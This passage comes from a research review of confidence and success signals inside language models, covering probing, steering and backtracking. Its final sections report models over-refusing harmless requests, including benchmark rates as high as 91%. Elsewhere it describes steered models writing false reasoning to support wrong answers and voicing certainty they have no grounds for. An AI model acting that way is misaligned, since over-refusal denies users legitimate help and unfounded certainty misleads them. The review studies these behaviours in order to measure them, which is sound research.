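where pᵢ is the probability of option *i*. With four options, entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one and ln 4, about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, since the next symbol can be nearly certain even after a sign error. The control is to compare moments that have the same entropy and check whether the signal still predicts the result.

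Agreement among repeated answers is harder to rule out. A model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia in all twenty attempts, giving the same wrong answer each time. Asked twenty times for a prime number above 100, it might give twenty different answers that are all correct. Researchers can group questions by agreement and test the signal within each group. This test is useful because models trained to forecast their own accuracy can end up tracking agreement instead.

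#### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, varied uncertainty and correctness one at a time in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers called features. Nearly all features are zero at any one token, and ideally each one represents something recognisable. To find out what a feature does, they set it to zero, calculated how this changes the activation, and ran the rest of the model with the changed activation.

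The study used 14,042 questions from MMLU, half to find features and half to check the results. It counted questions in the lowest quarter for entropy over the four answer letters as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and left out the middle half. Uncertainty features were defined as those more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and incorrectness features as those more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers. Llama had 700 features that met only the uncertainty definition, 255 that met only the incorrectness definition and 102 that met both. Gemma had 7,766, 3,778 and 934, respectively.

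Removing a single uncertainty feature in one of Llama's last layers cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. Removing incorrectness features one at a time barely changed accuracy on average (−0.03 points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma). Of the features that met both definitions, the researchers kept those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy (55 in Llama, 39 in Gemma), then removed them all at once. As a control, they removed the same number of random active features, screened in the same way.

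| Features removed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Uncertainty and incorrectness | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. Their evidence for distinct uncertainty features is fairly good, but they call the whole group "essential" when the word fits only some of the features. Of the 160 they tested in Llama, 63 passed the same screening, and removing those 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy.

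The case for distinct incorrectness features is much weaker. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others moved to the group that met both definitions. They also tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 are probably chance findings, and removing those would have no effect. The incorrectness features predicted right answers barely better than chance, which fits this explanation.

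The result for the combined group is the most useful for judging success signals. Removing these features lowered Llama's entropy from roughly 0.84 to roughly 0.21, but raised its accuracy by only one point, to 63%. Entropy is about 0.84 when a model puts 75% on one answer and splits the rest evenly, and about 0.21 when it puts 96% on one answer. The removal mostly made Llama overconfident, so its lower entropy was not a reliable sign of greater success.

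Three features from the combined group, all in layer 18, predicted whether Llama's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. Output entropy did slightly better, at 0.805, so this comparison gives no evidence that the features hold information the output lacks. The features still helped somewhat with abstention. When Llama had "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose it for 9% of questions and got 63.7% of the rest right. A classifier on the three features reached 66.0% while answering almost the same share of questions. The paper's higher figure of 81% comes from answering only 53% of the questions.

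This test can't separate entropy from agreement between repeated answers, because each answer is a single letter. Repeated answers are draws from the same four probabilities that determine the entropy, and two of them match with probability Σpᵢ². Separating the two measures requires longer answers.

### Saying "yes", and calling things good or true

A direction that only made a model more likely to write "yes" would look like confidence whenever the question was "Is your answer correct?" Inverting the question controls for this. Jiang and colleagues found that the value axis passes this test when they read the model's activations along it, then repeated the test with steering. They gave Qwen3-8B 400 partial solutions to AIME problems and asked it ten times per solution whether the answer would be right. Steering towards high value raised the share of "yes" replies, but lowered it when they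 asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*.

That rules out the word "yes", but the direction might still measure endorsement in general. "Yes, it is correct" and "No, it is not incorrect" both endorse the answer, so a direction for endorsement would also pass the inverted question. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) present evidence for such a direction in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variance, and projections onto it correlated with the model's choice at 0.89.

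They then built two more directions in the same way, one from judging whether words were positive or negative and the other from judging whether claims about the order of two letters were right. Projections onto the original direction correlated at 0.96 with those onto the word direction and at 0.995 with those onto the letter direction. "Good" and "true" thus seemed to lie on one dimension, which they named the Valence-Assent Axis.

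The directions themselves are less alike than those correlations suggest. Their similarity to the original was only 0.56 for words and 0.64 for letters. Projections onto different directions can still correlate strongly, depending on which activations are projected. For example, the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5) give 1, 2 and 5 when projected onto either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the projections correlate perfectly even though the directions are perpendicular. Activations for a small set of true and false statements vary mainly in one way, so many different directions will put the statements in the same order. The evidence supports a shared component of "good" and "true", but not a single dimension for both.

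Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis predicts the truth of the letter claims or only what the model will reply. The table shows the AUROC for predicting each, along with the model's accuracy, for four of their eight models.

| Model | Predicting the model's reply | Predicting the truth | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 69% |
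| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 78% |

Gemma's axis predicted its replies perfectly, but about half of those replies were wrong. Since half the claims were true, an accuracy of 51% alongside an AUROC of 0.71 suggests that Gemma heavily favoured one of the two replies, whatever the claim. A researcher who checked the axis only against Gemma's replies would have found a perfect "confidence" signal that was of limited use for catching errors. This problem doesn't show up in Qwen2.5-14B, because its replies are nearly always right. In the largest model, the axis separates true claims from false ones better than the model's replies do.

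Steering along the axis changed the models' arguments as well as their verdicts. When the researchers steered the models away from the truth, they increasingly wrote factually false reasoning consistent with the wrong answer. One model wrote that *i* comes before *h* to support the claim that "ice" precedes "house" in the alphabet. Steering also shifted the models' choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

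Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, where there is no claim to endorse. If they are right, calculations would separate endorsement from expected success, which can still be high or low before a sum. The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues already passes this test, because it predicted success on short sums before there was any answer to endorse. The yes-or-no tests of the value axis don't rule out endorsement in this way.

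#### Bad news that is correct

General positivity and success differ when a correct answer is unpleasant. For example, a model succeeds when it correctly reports that a tumour has spread and fails when it wrongly reports a cure. The possibility that a direction measures positivity instead of success is hardest to rule out for the functional welfare axis. The maze study, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports in its abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that the punishment vector promotes words of failure and impossibility, which is consistent with a success signal. It also reports that the vector aligns with negative emotion concepts and that steering with it makes models describe themselves in negative terms, which is equally consistent with general negativity. The comparison within confidence bins can't separate the two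 explanations, because it holds confidence fixed but lets tone vary.

A better control varies tone and correctness independently. *Value Entanglement* (2026) uses a similar control to study whether models confuse moral goodness with grammatical or economic value. Moral acts are usually pleasant to read about, so pleasantness might explain the confusion. To weaken that link, the study pairs pleasant clauses with immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses with moral ones. In a separate test that kept moral content neutral, pleasantness was significantly correlated with economic ratings in 8 of the 19 models that confused moral with economic value. Pleasantness may therefore contribute in some models, but it doesn't explain the effect in general. A similar test of a success signal would use right and wrong answers on both happy and miserable subjects. If the signal is higher for a wrong answer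 that reports a cure than for a right answer that reports a relapse, it is mostly measuring tone.

#### The boundary axis and the user's approval

In the guessing game used to derive the value axis, success and approval are nearly the same thing, because the goal is to get a +1 from the user. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate them by deriving a second direction, the "boundary" axis, from the same transcripts. It contrasts the paragraph written after the player's discovery has earned its first +1 with the paragraph in which the player made the discovery. The value axis contrasts two parts of a single paragraph, with no feedback between them.

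They compared the axes in ten models they had trained to pick a particular word from a list. The training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Before and after this training, they measured how often the favoured word scored highest on each axis. For the value axis, the rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's own reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list. For the boundary axis, the rate rose in both places.

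The two axes also differed under steering. When the researchers added the boundary axis to the favoured word's tokens in the user's list, the original, untrained model chose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. With the value axis, the rate was highest near zero steering and fell in both directions. They infer that the boundary axis encodes how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win approval, and that the value axis encodes the model's confidence in its own course of action.

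The two axes clearly differ, but it is less certain that their names describe what they measure. The boundary axis compares a later paragraph with an earlier one, so it may partly encode position in the game. The word test doesn't separate approval from success, because training rewarded the favoured word and picking it was also the task. A decisive test would have a user praise a wrong sum and scold a right one. A success signal should depend on whether the sum is correct, at least when the model can do the sum.

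### From one direction to one concept

Even if a direction passes every test so far, concluding that the model has a concept of success and that this direction is it relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, moving further along a direction means more of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples in common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, to find a single direction, the vector *v*, that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on the strength at which it was added. Adding α₁*v* steered the model towards one task, such as writing in a negative tone, while α₂*v*, α₃*v* and α₄*v* each steered it towards a different one. In another experiment,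 two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

These results undermine the common inference that if adding a vector makes a model act confidently, the vector means "confidence" at every strength. They also undermine the assumption that adding a success direction and a politeness direction yields polite success. They don't affect the probing evidence, because a probe measures activations that the model produces by itself, and its AUROC on new questions doesn't depend on what happens when someone adds the direction back in. The results also don't show that the value axis changes meaning with strength. Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, whereas a difference in means comes from averaging examples without such a search.

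Hewitt anticipates that last reply and rejects it, arguing that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too and that optimised vectors steer better, so anyone who thinks averages are more natural should define "natural" precisely. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear. The demand for a definition seems fair as a standard for theory, but even without one, researchers can steer at many strengths and see whether the behaviour changes steadily. A single fitted slope isn't enough, because in the word-choice test the value axis had its peak near zero, and a straight line through such points could be almost flat.

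Different directions can also have the same effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven styles of prompt to build vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The styles gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, but these directions worked about equally well on average. The size of the effect varied from one example to another. The similar steering effects of the value axis and the functional welfare axis are therefore weak evidence that they are the same direction.

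Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output scores is approximately α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the scores respond to each part of the activation. If *Jv₀* = 0 for some other vector *v₀*, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and no test of the output can tell *v* from *v* + *v₀*. The algebra is sound wherever such a *v₀* exists. It's less clear that their experiments found one. In the main test, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and automatic classifiers detected little difference. But these additions had a length of 1 whatever the length of the steering vector, so they may have been comparatively small.

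#### What random directions do

When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the vectors' lengths, adding a perpendicular vector in the Qwen model moved the output scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. They emphasise a different measure, the shift from adding a perpendicular vector divided by the gap between steering with *v* and steering with a random vector. This ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen, which they interpret as a sign that perpendicular changes are less disruptive. But if all these vectors moved the scores equally far in unrelated directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, by Pythagoras' theorem. In Qwen, a random vector of equal length therefore seems to disturb the output about as much as a real steering vector.

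A change in output is not by itself evidence of what a direction represents, so it needs to be compared with the effect of random directions on the *same behaviour*. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks, then steered along the probe's direction. This shifted the chance of choosing a given task by about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no firm preference. Random directions shifted it by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

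Comparing a steering vector with one random vector is not enough to show what its direction measures. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compares a vector for automated grading with a single random vector of equal length on several tests of misbehaviour. On the test for leaking information, reversing the sign of the grading vector raised the score from 0.72 to 0.88, while reversing the random one lowered it by the same amount, from 0.78 to 0.62. On a test involving murder, reversing the grading vector changed the score by 0.34, compared with 0.06 for the random one. Without the random vector, both results would have looked like effects of the grading direction.

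Comparing the direction with random vectors is a weak test, even with many of them, because most of a random vector lies outside the directions in which activations normally vary. A stricter control is a vector computed by the same method as the direction, but with the labels "right" and "wrong" shuffled before averaging. The maze study used a similar control, computing vectors by the same method before the model had learned the maze.

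The Gemma study also shows how to test a probe without steering. On topics left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a model that had only the task's text. The researchers then used instructions such as "You hate cheese" to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. On the tasks these instructions targeted, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.95. A success signal should likewise change when the same question becomes easier, such as when the model is given a calculator.

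### A checklist for a new success signal

1. Does the signal beat simple predictors, such as the question's text and length and the output's entropy, on a kind of question absent from its training?
2. Does it still predict success among questions with equal agreement across repeated answers?
3. How does it score confident mistakes, and did the researchers check it against actual results as well as the model's stated judgment?
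4. Does it reverse when the question asks whether the answer is wrong, and does it work when there is no claim to endorse?
5. Does it follow correctness when the right answer is unpleasant, or when the user praises the wrong one?
6. Does it change when the chance of success changes but the question stays the same?
7. When researchers steer with it, does the behaviour change steadily across many strengths and in both directions, while the text stays coherent?
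8. Is the effect larger than that of many random directions of equal size, and of directions built from shuffled labels?

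## Steering self-correction and backtracking

If a model uses its success signal to decide when to stop checking its work, raising the signal should make it backtrack less and lowering it should make it backtrack more. Researchers have tested this with the value axis, the confidence direction and the functional welfare axis. Backtracking changed as predicted each time, but there is less evidence that models normally use these signals to decide when to stop checking.

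### How steering works in practice

Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. For the value axis, Jiang and colleagues scale *v* to a length of 1 and add α*v* only at layer 21, so later layers receive the changed activation. A positive α pushes towards high value and a negative α towards low value. The same α can have a small effect in one model and an overwhelming effect in another, because activation lengths differ between models and between layers. Researchers therefore often express the strength as a percentage of the average activation length at that layer. If the average is 200, a strength of 25% adds a vector of length 50. This turns an activation of average length that is perpendicular to the axis by 14 degrees, and a strength of 100% turns it by 45 degrees.

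Jiang and colleagues steered every token, including those of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues first steered only the last token of a sentence where the model proposes an answer, and later steered every token from that point on, or from the start of the response. Later tokens depend on the activations of earlier ones, so small changes can build up. This is probably why Cheng and colleagues could use a strength of 100% on one token but kept to 10% for whole responses.

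Steering a model too strongly breaks its output. Continuously steering the Qwen model towards low confidence at a strength of 50% lengthened its responses by about 14,000 tokens on average and lowered its accuracy by 41 percentage points. Many of these responses reached the length limit without giving an answer, so someone who measured only length would mistake the breakdown for extreme self-doubt. The Olmo model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy when steered towards high confidence at 75%, so the safe range of strengths depends on both the model and the direction of steering.

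When Jiang and colleagues compared layers, they dropped any steering strength at which more than half of the output was degenerate. In the backtracking test, they counted only solutions that reached an answer. This is sensible, but it may understate the effect of low value, because a model that keeps rechecking its work without ever reaching an answer is not counted.

Accuracy also needs to be measured separately from fluency. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their form rather than by whether the conclusion is believable. Fluency largely held at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and clearly declined from 0.8, but performance on factual-knowledge tasks dropped sharply as steering suppressed the content of the text.

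### The value axis in mathematics and code

Steering towards high value raises Qwen3-8B's stated confidence in partial solutions to AIME problems, even when the question is inverted. Jiang and colleagues tested whether steering also changes the model's reasoning by having it solve 425 of the problems ten times each while they steered every token. They again counted a solution as backtracking if it contained at least one phrase such as "Wait". Without steering, 35% of solutions did. Steering towards high value lowered this share, and steering towards low value raised it. Steering along axes from several later layers, including 23 and 24, had the same effects on confidence and backtracking.

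This measure is crude because one "Wait" counts as much as twenty, longer solutions have more chances to include one, and a model could stop writing the word but still recheck its work. Jiang and colleagues did not report how steering changed the share of correct solutions, so we can't tell from their results whether the backtracking that steering removed was useful.

On 225 programming exercises, with ten attempts each, steering towards high value made the model write fewer lines, comments and type hints (labels that state what kind of data a function expects). Steering towards low value led to longer programs with rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret the shorter code as a sign of confidence. This is plausible, but a direction that only controlled brevity would have the same effect.

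One of their examples shows why explanation matters. The task is to decide whether one string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. They print three programs, written with low-value steering, no steering and high-value steering, and all three are wrong. Each returns "false" for turning "21" into "12", which takes a single sort. A long comment in the low-value program includes the false assumption that sorting "cannot change the relative order" of characters, which a reader could spot. The high-value program uses the same faulty method as the unsteered one, but without the type hints or any comments.

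Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without adding any vector. They trained 20 models to favour a particular word, then asked each to use that word when naming things in its code. The programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints than usual, while control words made little difference. In 11 models trained to avoid a word, using it had the opposite effect. A word like "vase" has no bearing on whether a program works, so the word gave the models no better grounds for predicting whether their code would work. In one printed example, about ants walking off a plank, the program written with the favoured word "vase" mixes up the ants walking left with those walking right, while the program written with the control word "candle" does not. That is a single case, but it would be worth testing whether favoured words make code less accurate as well as less explained.

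### Reasoning models that keep repeating an answer

Cheng and colleagues' three reasoning models are better for studying needless checking, because they usually settle on one answer and then restate it several times. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed between 52% and 62% of the proposed answers before the last one, but followed the last one less than 2% of the time.

The first experiment steered only the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word. Raising confidence lowered this probability by 22 percentage points in both Olmo and Qwen and by 34 in DeepSeek R1 Distill. Lowering confidence increased it by 36 points in Olmo, 42 in Qwen and 40 in DeepSeek R1 Distill.

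The next word is only part of the decision to stop, as a comparison with edited text shows. For this test, the researchers used proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, and checked whether it would now finish reasoning within 128 tokens. The figures for Qwen are typical:

| Change made at the proposal | Chance of a backtracking word next | Reasoning finished within 128 tokens |
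|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 7% |
| Steering towards high confidence | 13% | 22% |
| Adding "So the answer is" and the answer | 79% | 25% |
| Adding a confident sentence | 69% | 34% |

Steering nearly eliminated the backtracking word, but most responses continued reasoning anyway. Repeating the answer in a neutral sentence ended the reasoning about as often as steering did. Steering a single token therefore seems to delay reconsideration more often than it prevents it. Steering to lower confidence had a larger effect than editing the text. At final proposals, it kept Qwen reasoning past the next 256 tokens about 30% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers replaced the proposal with a hedged one.

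Continuous steering had much larger effects. The researchers restarted each model from an answer proposal and steered every new token. The table gives the average change after proposals that had not been final, using the steering strength the researchers judged best for each model and sign. The accuracy column covers all 500 starting points.

| Model | Steering | Further proposals | Further tokens | Accuracy (points) |
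|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +75% | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 | −25% | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | +25% | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −25% | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | +50% | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | −10% | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

A drop in proposals is better evidence of less rechecking than a drop in uses of "Wait", because a restated answer counts as a proposal whatever its wording. The small accuracy losses are less impressive than they look, because Cheng and colleagues picked these steering strengths partly for keeping accuracy close to its usual level, and half of the starting points were final proposals, where the model was about to stop anyway.

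A practical system would not know where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also steered whole responses at a strength of 10%. This shortened responses by 15% in Olmo, 8% in Qwen and 20% in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and lowered accuracy by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points. Olmo's score on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with only 30 problems that drop could be chance. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the lost accuracy but gave up about half or more of the reduction in length. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that early steering makes a model overconfident at the steps that determine the rest of the response.

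### Why the effect runs one way

Stated confidence and backtracking might move together because one influences the other, or because a single direction happens to affect both. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by comparing the confidence direction with the direction built from stopping. The table shows how much each behaviour changed between steering down and steering up.

| Model | Direction built from | Chance of a backtracking word (points) | Stated confidence (0–9 scale) |
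|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | stopping | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | stopping | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | stopping | 81.4 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the direction built for that purpose, but the stopping direction hardly changed confidence. A third direction, built from proposals with a high or low chance of a backtracking word, had an even more one-sided effect, changing that chance by 79 to 95 points and stated confidence by at most 1.1.

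This result would be expected if confidence feeds into the decision to backtrack, because changing confidence would then affect the decision without the reverse being true. It also counts against the simpler explanation that the confidence direction only reads the next word, since the direction built from the next word should then have moved confidence as well. Another test counts against the explanation that the confidence direction measures how far along the response is. Later proposals tend to have higher confidence, but when the researchers matched the high- and low-confidence examples by position, they removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

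The evidence for a causal effect still has gaps. Cheng and colleagues tested stated confidence by adding each direction at the end of the confidence question, after the model had processed its proposal. If readiness to stop affects confidence, it may do so earlier, so a fairer test would add the stopping direction at the proposal and ask about confidence afterwards. They also compared the confidence direction with other meaningful directions but not with random ones, so it isn't clear how much of the change in backtracking a random push of the same size would have caused. Random pushes are unlikely to explain all of it, because backtracking rose with one sign and fell with the other in all three models.

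The evidence is fairly good that confidence can drive backtracking, but weaker that it usually does. In DeepSeek R1 Distill, steering with the confidence direction had its largest effect on backtracking words, yet without steering, the model's projections onto that direction were unrelated to whether it stopped. Cheng and colleagues accept that models may not use the direction as much as steering does.

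### Punished moves, and models that do not respond

The functional welfare axis was not derived from statements of confidence, so it provides a useful independent test. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov steered along this axis on GSM8K and found that the punishment vector caused "pathological backtracking", while the reward vector had the opposite effect. Calling backtracking "pathological" involves judgment as well as measurement. *Desiderata for Functional Welfare Experiments on LLMs*, a LessWrong post that builds on this work, uses the word for reactions to failure that go beyond what the failure warrants. By that standard, backtracking is pathological when a model rechecks a correct sum again and again, but not when it rechecks a wrong one.

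Such steering works even in models that have only been pretrained, which is surprising given a result from Ward, Lin and colleagues in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). They built a backtracking vector from a base model's activations. The vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model later trained from that base model, but not in the base model itself. The two results are compatible if the vectors act at different points. Ward and colleagues' vector may represent something that only reasoning training connects to writing "Wait", while the punishment vector may make the text sound as if things are going badly, and even a base model would continue such text with corrections.

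Steering can also fail when applied to a reasoning model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (2026), Liu and Sreedhar studied common errors of judgment, such as ignoring how rare something is, rather than confidence. In an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of biased answers moved steadily from 31% to 69% as they varied the steering strength from one extreme to the other. In a related model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate varied within about five points and showed no steady trend, even though a probe could still detect the same distinction in the model's activations.

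This failure doesn't carry over to reasoning models in general, since Cheng and colleagues got large effects from steering another model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They set the steering strength relative to the length of the activation vectors, while Liu and Sreedhar used the same fixed scale for both of their models. Liu and Sreedhar say their result does not rule out better-calibrated steering. The two studies also differ in model size and in the behaviour they tried to steer. Anyone steering a new model should first retune the strength and layer, and should not assume that a signal they can read from the activations can also be used to steer the model.

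### What fewer second thoughts cost

Stopping saves time without reducing accuracy when the model already has the right answer, but it removes the chance to find the error when the answer is wrong. Average accuracy can stay almost unchanged even when both effects occur, because the answers saved in some cases offset those lost in others.

Cheng and colleagues measured the two cases separately. They looked at problems where the model sometimes got the answer right and sometimes wrong, restarted it from wrong and from right proposals, and recorded where it ended up. The totals for the three models are:

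| Outcome | No steering | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, ended right | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 136 of 744 (18.3%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 58 of 652 (8.9%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |

Raising confidence made the models more likely to keep their answers, right or wrong. They corrected 24 fewer wrong answers and changed 13 fewer right answers to wrong ones. Lowering confidence increased both numbers. Qwen hardly changed in either case. The differences are small, and the effective sample is smaller than the totals because each proposal contributed four continuations.

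Taken at face value, the figures show when extra confidence pays. If a share *q* of the model's proposals on such problems is right, raising confidence changes its accuracy by about

2.0q − 3.2(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only when *q* is above roughly 0.62. On easy problems a model is usually well above that, and a confidence boost is a cheap way to save effort. On hard ones it may be below, and there the boost removes corrections faster than it protects good answers. Olmo's lower score on AIME under steering is consistent with this, though its size is uncertain.

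Steering also changes the wording of answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, Olmo reached 107 as the answer to an AIME problem. Without steering, it then questioned whether the answer might be smaller. When steering raised its confidence from the same point in the text, it wrote that it had been "consistently arriving at 107" and stopped. The answer was right, but the model had no more evidence for it with steering than without. If 107 had been wrong, steering would have removed the reader's only visible warning. This kind of steering raises expressed certainty without improving the reasons for it, so it does not make a model more honest. For that, expressed certainty would have to rise mainly on right answers.

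Steering might also weaken the model's ability to notice failure. *Desiderata for Functional Welfare Experiments on LLMs* argues that the welfare axis both influences how a model reacts to failure and tracks whether it is failing, so pushing activations up the axis could in effect give the model a false belief that it has succeeded. The post considers this less serious for steering than for training, because the change lasts only while the steering is applied, and it leaves the size of the damage as an open question. It calls for testing whether a steered model can still tell its successes from its failures. On AIME, that would mean steering Qwen towards high value and asking it about its right and wrong solutions separately. If the "yes" rate rose equally for both, steering would have made the model more confident without making it better at telling them apart.

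## Steering refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot may decline to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request mentions a weapon. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request that looks like a harmful one. The model may be misjudging the harm, or it might decline because it expects its attempt to go badly, whatever the risk. The second explanation would fit the way models usually word their refusals, as inability ("I can't", "I'm unable to"). If it is right, raising a success signal should reduce over-refusal and lowering it should increase it.

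### Counting needless refusals

The full OR-Bench (Over-Refusal Benchmark) has about 80,000 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* reports results for 26 models on a public subset of 150 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which a model should answer, and 150 harmful prompts, which it should refuse. A program searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. Both sets are necessary because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

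Youden's J is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones has a J of 0.75, while one that refuses both equally often has a J of zero. The subtraction matters because models that refuse nearly all dangerous prompts can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. On the leaderboard for Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench*, a test built from biology prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusals of benign prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

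Classifying every reply as either a refusal or an answer misses some behaviour. The accompanying paper, *RefusalBench* (2026), found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged but still partly helped with dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A reply can also fail to answer without containing a refusal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress in front of otherwise unchanged requests and counted every reply without a substantive answer as a refusal. For harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. In their opening example, the model comforts the user and ignores the question. A search for refusal phrases could easily count that reply as an answer.

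### Steering along the welfare axis

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found that adding the punishment vector made models refuse more, while adding the reward vector made them refuse less. The same happened in models without maze training, so they can't have learned to refuse from the maze. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes confidence, backtracking and refusals of benign prompts as moving "in lockstep" along this reward-punishment axis.

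We would expect all three behaviours to change together if one estimate of success influenced them, but other causes could produce the same pattern. The punishment vector promotes words of failure and impossibility, which are the words that open a refusal. Steering that made "cannot" a more likely first word would produce refusals even if the model had not estimated its chances of success, because the rest of the reply has to follow from its opening.

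Negative tone is another possible cause, since the punishment vector also aligns with negative emotions. The distress experiment gives this some support, because the added sentence made the prompt more unpleasant without making the question harder, and Qwen's needless refusals quadrupled. However, it is unclear how distress leads to refusal. Distress moved Qwen's activations on harmless requests only 0.21 standard deviations towards refusal. When Miao and colleagues reversed the shift in a set of refusal-related features, refusals fell from 22.9% to 18.8%, compared with 21.4% when they did the same with random features, so most of the increase remained. A model might also reasonably be more cautious with a distressed user, for reasons that have little to do with tone or expected success.

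Even if the axis represents expected success, steering shows only that it can cause refusals. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives a cautionary example involving a different direction, a "pain axis" studied by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg. The model often chose the harmful option under steering, but never did in some contexts that raised its projection on that axis without steering. To show that expected failure causes ordinary over-refusal, researchers would need to find that, among equally sensitive prompts, an unsteered model refuses more often when its projection is low.

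### Lack of knowledge and risk of harm

If some refusals of harmless requests come from expected failure, they should resemble the refusals a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these knowledge-based refusals with safety refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote prompts in groups of four, on the same topic and in nearly the same words. Each group had an unanswerable prompt, an inappropriate prompt, and a control for each, in which a small edit made the request answerable or harmless. For example, "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" is unanswerable with a fictional target and inappropriate with a real, sensitive one.

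The study used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a copy of each that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the 213 groups in which all six models refused the two problem prompts and answered the two controls. This keeps the comparison clean but excludes the borderline prompts where over-refusal happens.

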